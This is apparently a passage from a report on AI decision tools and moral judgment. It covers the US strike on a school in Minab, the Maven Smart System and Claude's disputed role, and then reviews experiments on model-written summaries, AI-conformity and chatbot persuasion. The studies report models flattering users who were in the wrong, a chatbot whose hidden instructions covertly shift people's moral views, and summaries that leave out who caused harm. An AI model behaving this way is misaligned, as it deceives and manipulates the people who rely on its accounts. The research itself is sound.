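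One account in *NAZA* suggests that more information would not always have helped. An intelligence officer told Abraham and Szor about hundreds of cases in which he knew, before clearing the strike, that families were going about their lives. He described hearing a man talking to his wife, a television, prayers and a crying baby, so he knew of these people as more than a number. Asked why he gave the clearance, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." But Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 soldiers who had taken an active part in the war, so their film is a poor guide to how many others heard the same sounds and refused.

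## Maven Smart System and the school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US forces struck a primary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. The Americans who approved the strike apparently did not know that the target was a school, whereas the officer in *NAZA* could hear the people he cleared a strike on. US forces were choosing targets with a decision tool called Maven Smart System. The most important mistake was probably an old database entry, though critics soon blamed AI.

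### From a yellow box to a strike order

The software company Palantir builds Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, an AI programme that the Pentagon founded in 2017. The system puts intelligence and strike planning on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024, the version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.

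The Pentagon's public demonstrations show how a strike proceeds. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for possible targets, and a yellow box appears around each one. The military calls this a "detection", and human analysts are responsible for checking it. A user selects a detection as a target. The software then proposes and ranks the forces that could hit it, comparing how far away they are, how soon they could strike and how much fuel they would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result without leaving the program.

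In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these steps as "coming up with a course of action, to now actioning that target". He said staff had previously needed eight or nine systems and spent their time "moving detections left and right". The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that a "course of action" includes the direction of the attack and the choice of munitions.

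"Actioning" is a euphemism in Bandura's sense, since the word could equally describe routine office work. "Course of action" is an abstract term for a plan to bomb something. A computer-vision model estimates that a patch of an image resembles a launcher or a truck, but "detection" implies that the object is really there. That word could therefore make an operator too confident without making a strike seem any less serious. No published experiment appears to have tested these terms on Maven's users. Stanley used them in a talk, and the buttons in the software may be labeled differently.

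An AI system can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing who is inside. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from Syria in 2019. A man called Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends while US special forces were raiding the nearby compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven correctly detected the friends' vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

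Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. A cell of 20 has far fewer people who might recognise a school. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven improves accuracy or reduces harm to civilians.

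### What language models add

Language models let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary English. The models can also search thousands of detections for patterns and help develop courses of action. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposed courses of action and advances part of the plan from the same screen. The demonstration showed features Palantir was still planning, so it is weak evidence of what officers saw in 2026.

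The change affects wording because a language model can write whole sentences about a target. An analyst can check a yellow box against the picture beneath it, but to check a sentence about a building, the analyst has to identify and open its source documents. If those documents are wrong, a faithful summary will be wrong too.

### A school in the target file

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances and a sports field, and its walls were blue and pink. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that anyone could have found the school online.

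28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes how staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. One father offered a lift to two relatives younger than his ten-year-old son, but they said their own father was coming. He took his son to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

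Accounts differ about the label in the target file. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the strike as saying that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another source knew of an arms depot in the area and was unsure whether officials had confused it with the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the building was classified as a naval facility. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" marked the building as a military target when it reached Centcom.

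An officer could have read any of these labels as a statement of fact. None of them is a euphemism, and "naval facility" had once been accurate.

The military had several chances to discover the mistake. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years late. Cohen reports for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders more recently bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. The table lists the main opportunities the military missed.

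| Information | Where it was | What happened to it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's 2019 note | A tool with no link to the target database | It never reached commanders | The Decoder |
| The school's website | The public internet | Nobody used it to correct the target file | Reuters |
| The list of sites the military must not strike | A Pentagon office | Work on updating it stopped after staff cuts | Associated Press |
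| Warnings about old intelligence | Military databases | Senior commanders bypassed them | Cohen |

Old imagery is a weaker explanation for the strike than it first appears. The military reportedly relied on seven-year-old pictures, which would date them to about 2019. The fence was up by 2016, and The Washington Post found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. If those dates are right, even the old pictures should have shown features that were odd for a naval building. A reviewer who expected a military site may not have looked for a playground, and the label could have created that expectation.

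The staff cuts also explain the strike only in part. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made deep cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office that was updating the no-strike list. One former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. But Wes Bryant, who had worked at the office since 2024, said it was well known there that the list was out of date. The cuts appear to have stopped the office from fixing an existing problem, and nobody has shown that it would otherwise have updated the list for Minab before the strike.

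### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

The most careful count comes from Airwars, a London group that documents civilian casualties. By early July it had identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents, each of whom lost at least one child. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168 and the number of injured between 95 and 111. Iranian state media have given higher figures, including a death toll of at least 175.

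The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The investigating officer reportedly submitted a first version in April, but Centcom kept it. In a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators demanded the complete investigation and an unclassified version by 20 July.

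In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report on the Minab school strike would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story. The Pentagon appears not to have published it by late November. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was responsible, but conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

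The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace it. Most of what is publicly known about the mistake therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies.

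### Bad data, trust in AI or a fast procedure

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives the simplest explanation, which is that the compound was a fixed site the military had probably put on a target list years earlier. People compiled that list and failed to correct it. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the building had not already been on a target list, and warned against assuming that Maven was involved.

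This explanation fits the 2019 note and the wrong classification well. Albergotti also suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, but that depends on its instructions. A model told to search the internet for every address might have found the school's website, but one told to rank the entries in a target database would have ranked the school as a "factory". Some targeting experts now want an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, which suggests that the military did not routinely run one.

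Critics have instead blamed overreliance on AI, and Maven was central to the campaign. It suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. But no published account describes an officer who trusted Maven over evidence that the target was a school. Commanders reportedly bypassed the system's own warnings about old intelligence, which is almost the opposite of automation bias.

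A third possible explanation, that the procedure had no place for doubt, is only partly right. The analyst who had doubts in 2019 could write them down but could not attach them to the target, so the building's identity looked settled to later reviewers. Warnings about old intelligence did reach senior officers, but the officers could proceed without resolving the doubt. US doctrine also provides for a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence, but makes it optional. It is unclear whether Centcom carried it out, although one former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

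The pace of the strikes probably mattered more than any single word. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on the target list, and much of the work took place beforehand, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone had to approve a target. Even so, three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the operation's speed and scale.

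Striking targets faster also leads to more errors, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose that one target record in 1,000 is as wrong as the one for Minab. A campaign that strikes 100 targets would probably hit no such places. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 13,000 targets had been struck in Iran by the end of the first month. At the invented error rate, 13 of them would be places like the school. Maven could contribute to deaths at such places just by letting the military use its old list faster, even if the software made no mistakes.

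Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, warns against relying too heavily on machines, but he also told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. A military with too few targeting specialists will find it harder to check a target list, whether a person or a machine produced it.

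### What Claude did

Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven during the strikes, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Post attributes the suggestions to Maven, which it describes as "powered in part" by Claude. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents whose contents feed into Maven, and that language models are still far from being able to make targeting decisions.

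Some of the disagreement may come from confusing Maven with Claude, which is only one of its components. The figure of 1,000 is also close to CSIS's count of the targets that the military struck with Maven's help, but Claude did not necessarily propose those targets. Computer-vision models, a ranking algorithm or a person could have selected any of them.

None of these accounts shows that Claude processed the school's record. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and it is unclear whether the school was among them. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post. Anthropic's rules forbid using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but that restriction would not have protected the school, because people approved the target.

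The unpublished investigation might establish whether Claude summarised the file. If Claude did so and left out the 2019 note despite having access to it, it would have contributed directly to the mistake. Without access to the note, though, it would have had little reason to question the classification.

### Misinformed or desensitized

A label can contribute to a wrongful killing by misinforming the operator or by desensitizing him. A misinformed operator objects to killing children but believes the building is a factory, while a desensitized operator knows that children are inside and minds less than he should. Asking what would happen if somebody corrected the label helps tell the two apart, because the misinformed operator would stop, while the desensitized one might carry on.

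The evidence from Minab supports the explanation that the people who developed the target were misinformed. A US official told the Associated Press that they did not know the building was a school. Military experts told Albergotti that the military would have removed it from the target list if anyone had identified it as one. Those experts may have too much faith in the system they once served, but their claim is consistent with a no-strike list that covers schools. By contrast, the Israeli officer who heard a family and cleared the strike anyway already had the information that would have corrected a misleading label.

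The wrong label can explain the approval without any loss of conscience, though it doesn't rule one out. Cummings's moral buffer may also have been present, since a cruise missile's crew never sees the building it destroys. But even a crew fully aware of how wrong it is to kill children would have fired at what it believed was a factory.

The bypassed warnings are harder to explain this way. Commanders who ignored them knew that some of the intelligence was old, even if they did not know about the school. Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Someone more worried about killing civilians might have waited, so a weakened conscience could have contributed. Pressure from superiors could also explain the decision, as could an honest but bad judgment that delay was more dangerous.

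Nobody has reported that vocabulary influenced the commanders, but the warnings may have been worded abstractly. Common Dreams, citing CNN, reports a message that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", which describes a fault in a file. A warning could instead have read, "Nobody has checked since 2019 whether civilians use this building." Both would require the same work, but the second gives the reader a reason to picture who might be there. Given the experiments on euphemisms, officers would plausibly take the second more seriously, though they might ignore it too if they saw hundreds of identical warnings.

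Language that misinforms operators also needs a different remedy from language that desensitizes them. Replacing "actioning" with "bombing" would not have corrected the record for Minab. A link between the analyst's tool and the target database might have saved the school, even if Maven's wording had stayed the same.

### "AI error"

Some critics object to blaming AI at all, because a phrase such as "AI error" leaves out the people involved. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. The United States described the first, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, as a "tragic incident", and the second, which killed ten civilians in 2021, as a "tragic mistake".

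Those phrases leave out who made the mistake. "AI error" also blames something that nobody can court-martial. In Bandura's terms, it displaces responsibility. Because the phrase is used after the harm, it can't affect that decision, but it may make the next one easier. The headline of O'Connor's article likewise describes AI as betraying the war, although the article cautions against putting all the blame on the machine.

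Blaming bad data can hide who was responsible just as well. A US official attributed the delay in the Minab inquiry to failures that went back years and involved many layers. That may be true, but it spreads responsibility so widely that no one seems to have much of it. Even an emphatic statement about human control can leave the person unidentified. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". At the time, the public did not know who had approved the school as a target, and the Pentagon has still not named anyone.

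The closest recent experiment found little effect of such language on whom people blame. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these texts used human-like descriptions, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other half used wording such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants considered cases in which an AI had caused harm and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself from most to least responsible.

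The human-like wording barely changed people's views. For the texts on both technologies combined, the results favoured no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to the developer, the user or the AI. For the texts on language models alone, the results favoured no effect for the developer but were inconclusive for the user and the AI.

Answers to the responsibility questions may also have been hard to change by any means. To check that reading could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave 97 participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The articles made participants much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but did not change how they ranked the responsibility of users or developers either. The data were 4.8 times as likely if there had been no shift as if there had been one for users, and 3.3 times as likely for developers.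 Perhaps people have firm views about responsibility, or perhaps the ranking was too coarse to register a small change.

The experiment is still a reason not to assume that every human-like verb misleads the public. It is weaker evidence about "AI error", because participants read general explanations of a technology, not competing accounts of one accident. An account of Minab that mentions only an AI error differs in more than wording, because it leaves out the analyst's note and the bypassed warnings. The participants also had only three parties to rank. For Minab, they would have had to divide the "user" into the analysts who maintained the target file, the officers who reviewed it and the commanders who bypassed the warnings.

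## Advice and summaries written by language models

A language model writes new sentences for every case, and the operator may be the first person to read them. By contrast, Maven's designers chose the word "detection" once, so anyone can examine it and object. Some researchers compare models' summaries with the source texts to see what the models changed. Others give people a model's advice and measure how their moral judgments change. Hardly any have done both in one experiment.

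### Softer in some summaries, harsher in others

A summary can change the tone of its source without containing a false statement. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had four language models summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews, then had another model classify every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's tone differed from the source's in 21.86 percent of cases. The table gives the rates for the interviews, as shares of all 1,000.

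| Model | Any change of tone | Negative to neutral | Neutral to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.8% | 11.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.9% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 9.9% | 7.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 26.2% | 13.1% | 7.3% |

The models tended to make the tone of their sources more neutral. Every model made negative interviews neutral more often than it made neutral ones negative, which suggests a slight tendency to soften, but with the product reviews, the models mostly removed praise. The rates include the classifier's mistakes, and Alessa and colleagues did not compare the models with human summarisers.

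In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC articles written by people and by 27 language models. Three language models voted on whether each summary framed the event, for instance by assigning blame or using loaded words, and the researchers corrected the totals using expert labels for 320 summaries. People framed about 53 percent of their summaries of political news, and nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, did so more often. People framed only 31 percent of their summaries of health and science news, and many of the larger models exceeded that rate too. In one pair, the human writer reported that some South African burgers and sausages were made from donkeys, water buffalo or goats, while the model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal".

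There is no general answer to whether language models soften or sharpen wording. All the models studied are old, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The weaker systems used less framing than people did, partly because their summaries were poor, so better-written summaries are not necessarily more neutral.

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a military decision tool. It tested how small open models label reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon, using six categories that included "battles" and "violence against civilians". Google's Gemma 3 4B mislabelled up to 18.29 percent of battles as violence against civilians, but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. An analyst who relied on it would mistake some fighting between armed groups for attacks on civilians.

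Some models applied the harsher label unevenly. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B recognised genuine attacks on civilians 22.5 percentage points less often in events involving state forces than in events involving other groups. The gap was 12.5 points for OLMo 2 7B, but Llama 3.2 3B showed none, and Mistral showed no reliable gap in Cameroon. The wording of the reports had a more consistent effect. When the researchers inserted phrases that cast an actor as illegitimate, up to 66.7 percent of the labels changed in Cameroon and up to 34.2 percent in Nigeria. Such phrases hardly affected two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained on 81,104 African conflict events, so this weakness is probably fixable.

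### What drops out

Operators are more likely to miss what a summary omits than what it distorts, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look for an omission. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) examined how many morally loaded words language models keep when they summarize news articles, using articles in which people had already marked those words, about 24 per article. When asked for a plain summary of up to 200 words, Llama-3-70B and Command R+ each kept about six of them, and DeepSeek R1 kept five.

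The length limit explains only part of the loss. When the researchers supplied a list of words to keep, the same models preserved more than eight within the same limit, and automated measures of quality hardly changed. The loss was greatest for quotations. The articles averaged 2.33 quotations containing a moral word, while Llama's plain summaries averaged 0.38. In a case file, a quotation may be the only record of the affected person's own words.

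Eight experts in media and communication rated Llama's summaries of 24 articles and explained their preferences. Of their comments on the plain summaries, 57.9 percent were about lost moral framing. When the model had to identify the moral words itself and keep them, that share fell to 21.3 percent, but 23.4 percent of the comments were complaints that it had added moral framing to neutral passages. A model told by a designer to preserve the seriousness of a file may therefore add moral framing where the file has none.

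A summary can also leave out the person who did the harm. Suppose a report reads, "Officer Lee hit Daniel, 16, with a baton while he was sitting down." A model could shorten this to "Use of force during the detention of a minor". The short version is true, but it omits the officer, the baton and the fact that the boy was sitting down. It uses nominalization, which turns a verb such as "detain" into a noun, so the writer doesn't have to name who did it. According to *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), ChatGPT uses nouns and nominalizations extensively.

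That is a reason to suspect that summaries leave out who performed an action, but it does not show how often they do. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites research on news reports of police killings whose sentence structure obscures who was responsible. The paper defines such erasure but does not measure it. Under its definition, a summary erases information it should reflect when it gives that information less emphasis than a better summary would.

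Models that edit or rewrite whole texts also change what the texts emphasise. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), rewritten personal stories described events less as they happened and more in retrospect, in more abstract terms. Cohn noticed a similar difference between the survivors' account of a nuclear attack and the general's. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models' edits made essays more positive, and in one example removed any mention of the drawbacks of self-driving cars. Human editors barely changed the emotional tone.

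Softer wording can also harm the person described by making their needs look smaller. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Google's Gemma summarised care records more bluntly for men, with phrases such as "he is disabled", than for women, with phrases such as "she requires assistance". It also gave less emphasis to women's physical and mental health. Llama 3 showed no such difference. A care manager who used Gemma's summaries to ration help might give women less of it, even without holding them in lower regard.

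### A robotic voice with reasons

If a tool's wording can change a moral judgment, an explanation might change it more than a bare answer would. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 165 people in Russia. The study adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people gave answers they could see were wrong because everyone else in the room had given them.

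Participants faced 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. The rest either joined a video call with six actors posing as participants or heard recordings of a synthetic voice that they believed was an autonomous AI. The recordings gave some people only an answer and gave others an answer with a sentence or two of ethical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or recordings gave answers that went against prevailing moral norms. Participants answered aloud and then filled in a private form.

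| Influence | Conformity score (lower means more conformity) | Private answers that differed from spoken ones |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 1.12 | 56.15% |
| AI with reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

The AI that gave reasons influenced people significantly more than the AI that gave none, by 0.8 of a standard deviation. Its influence did not differ significantly from that of the six people, but with only about 40 participants in each group, this doesn't establish that the two were equal. The data are compatible with the six people having more influence than the AI that gave reasons, also by 0.8 of a standard deviation.

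Many people in the video call wrote a different answer in private from the one they had given aloud, so the group had changed their behaviour more than their opinions. Those who heard the AI's reasons nearly always wrote what they had said. Venerina and colleagues conclude that these people had revised their judgments. That is plausible, but people who have just answered aloud may also want to stay consistent, and those listening to a recording have no one to hide their real opinion from.

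The paper is unclear about which moral position the AI took. Its methods section describes scripted answers that put moral rules ahead of saving more lives, but its examples and discussion describe an AI that favoured saving more lives. It also reports that the answers used to score conformity came from the control group, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that contradicted that group. The finding about reasons needs a clearer replication.

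*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,269 people read advice on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Of those who read a ChatGPT argument for pushing, 70 percent thought pushing was right, compared with 27 percent of those who read an argument against it. When the researchers deleted the arguments and left only the advice, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. People who followed the advice found it more plausible with an argument, but they followed it just as often without one. The researchers suspect that people faced with a painful dilemma will accept almost any advice that gets them out of it.

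Repetition may explain why the two studies conflict. Krügel's participants read one piece of advice, while Venerina's heard the same voice give several objectionable answers in a row. In interviews, several people who had heard no reasons said the AI must be poorly trained. Reasons may matter most when a recommendation would otherwise look like a malfunction. If so, adding model-written explanations to a decision tool could weaken operators' resistance to recommendations they would otherwise refuse.

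### Five minutes with a chatbot

Neither experiment shows whether the influence lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) followed 53 young adults in Hong Kong for two weeks. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot discussed the act itself for four of the acts, and a harmless topic, such as cats and dogs, for the other four.

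The chatbot had hidden instructions to shift the participant's rating of the act. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by citing considerations such as the person's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the damage was reversible. If the rating was below 5, it tried to raise it by emphasising foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the people affected. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was chosen at random. The chatbot never stated its aim. A summary can influence judgment in the same way through the facts it includes.

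| Conversation | Rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a milder view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot shifted people's judgments in both intended directions, making them about half a point more lenient or a point and a quarter stricter on a nine-point scale. Teng and colleagues report these as large standardised effects, from 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations just after the conversation and from 1.04 to about 2 at follow-up. Ratings at those two times did not differ significantly, although the paper's summary describes the effect as growing over the two weeks.

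Because of the hidden rule, the chatbot pushed people towards the middle of the scale unless they had started there, and the paper gives no separate results for those who had. The study therefore doesn't show that the chatbot could have turned disapproval into approval, or made a moderate person extreme. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the average without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues found no such drift during the five-minute conversations. Over the next two weeks, though, people's high ratings fell for acts they had never discussed, while their ratings for the discussed acts held steady. Some of the lasting difference may therefore have appeared without any persuasion. The comparison conversations were about topics such as pets, so thinking about the act for five minutes might have been enough to moderate some people's views.

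Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the persuasive chatbot's purpose because they rated it about as likeable and convincing as the harmless one. This evidence is indirect, since a person can like a chatbot and still recognize its purpose. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was designed to do would have been a better test.

The chatbot had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the offender. Their answers shifted slightly overall, but the shift disappeared within two weeks, and people who had become more lenient about an act did not reliably want less punishment for it. An operator's decision is closer to the punishment question than to the immorality rating, so a chatbot might change operators' feelings about an act more than their decisions, like the term "soft commission" in the French experiment.

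### Being told you were right

A chatbot can affect moral judgment without a hidden rule, because many models tend to agree with whoever is asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini versions, endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The Decoder describes one post by someone who left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and regretted the lack of bins.

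Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. Some participants imagined themselves in an everyday conflict, in the place of someone Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, without knowing about that verdict. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after endorsement than after criticism.

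| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply credited to an AI or a person (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When people wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read endorsement. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating. The effects were smallest in the live chat, where people knew the whole history of the quarrel. That fits the euphemism experiments, in which wording mattered less to people who had more detail.

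The experiments had no neutral reply because the researchers found that people often took attempts at neutrality as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism making people reconsider. This matters to designers because, if most of the difference came from criticism, removing flattery from a tool would achieve little unless something also challenged the operator.

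Neither a colder tone nor crediting the reply to an AI reduced the effect on people's judgments, which suggests that simple warning labels may not help much. People also rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. A company that improves its product by asking operators which replies they like could unintentionally make it more sycophantic.

The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is one reason people became less willing to make amends, though they did not test it separately. Abstract wording also leaves out the other person, but these replies do so in a friendly, conversational tone. An operator who typed "I'm planning to close this case, does that seem reasonable?" might get a fluent account of the operator's reasons that doesn't mention the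 child.

### From volunteers to operators

The experiments on conformity, lasting change and sycophancy tested volunteers in Russia, young adults in Hong Kong and members of the American public, none of whom were recruited for their profession. Other experiments on AI advice have included professionals, such as the clinicians in Adam and colleagues' crisis-hotline study and the critical care physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study. Those experiments measured decisions about whether to call the police or how to treat patients, not how wrong the participants thought a harm was. No published experiment appears to have tested whether prose written by a language model changes the moral judgment of people whose job is to approve acts that cause harm.

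Training should protect operators to some extent. A caseworker who has closed hundreds of files has firmer views about when to close one than a student has about a manager's favouritism, and may spot a bad argument faster. The physicians in Sivaraman's study improved on many of the poor recommendations they received. But their training covered the medicine involved, and it is less clear that a targeting officer's training prepares him to notice when a summary leaves out the people living near the target.

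Unlike someone judging a trolley problem, operators have to answer for what they do. That gives them a reason to check the tool's account, but also to accept a ready-made justification. A model-written paragraph citing policy and proportionality would look good in the record even if the operator had doubts. Krügel's participants took advice that relieved them of a dilemma, and an operator who faces dilemmas all day has more reason to take such advice.

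The experiments may understate the danger to operators who read a summary in place of the file, because those operators depend on the model for the facts themselves. Teng's participants could picture the teacher and the ruler for themselves, and Cheng's knew their own quarrels, so the chatbot could influence only how they interpreted the facts. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophancy had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and operators might well see a tool that way if their employer has approved it.

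These experiments provide less evidence about colleagues than about any other protection. Participants mostly used the AI alone, whereas an operator can ask a colleague, and a supervisor or lawyer may review the decision. Those checks help only if the others know something the operator doesn't. If everyone reads the same model-written summary, they may agree only because none of them has seen what it left out.

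## Interface designs meant to keep the operator's conscience engaged

If a summary leaves out the people a decision will affect, an agency can cheaply rewrite its notices to include them. Other designs require more from operators, who must answer a question, accept responsibility in writing, or hear an argument against what they are about to do. Researchers have tested few of these designs, mostly on students and online volunteers, so the case for them still rests largely on their designers' expectations.

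### A benefit notice, from code to sentences

Suppose a benefits office uses a decision tool to check whether households still qualify for help with rent. The office, the people and the figures are fictional. A caseworker called Priya opens a case and sees one line:

> Case 40817. ELIG-R7. Disposition: cease. Priority: routine.

Priya knows that R7 means an income above the limit, so the line doesn't deceive her. But it leaves out the family, the money and any sign of doubt. A full version might read:

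> The tool recommends stopping Dana Harris's housing benefit of £640 a month. Dana lives with her two children, aged four and nine. Her January payslip was £55 over the limit, but the limit applies to usual income, and nobody has checked whether January included overtime. If you approve, Dana will not get the payment due on 1 March, which could put the family's home at risk. She can appeal, but appeals take about six weeks and she would receive nothing in the meantime. Staff checked 100 similar recommendations last year and found that 18 were wrong. What evidence do you have about her usual pay?

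| Addition | What it gives Priya | Fact or persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" a benefit of £640 a month | A plain name for the act, and its size | Fact |
| Dana's name, her children and their ages | The people the decision will affect | Facts, though the choice to show them can persuade |
| £55 over the limit in January | The reason for the recommendation, in a form she can check | Fact |
| No check for overtime | What the office doesn't know | Fact |
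| The missed payment and the six-week appeal | The consequences | Fact, if the office's records support the estimate |
| 18 wrong out of 100 | How often the tool makes this mistake | Fact about the tool, not about Dana |
| The question about usual pay | Something to find out | Neither, if the wording stays neutral |
| The final sentence | A feeling about what to decide | Persuasion |

The final sentence should go. Nobody has established that Dana works hard or that she will lose her home, and "over £55" implies that the limit is petty.

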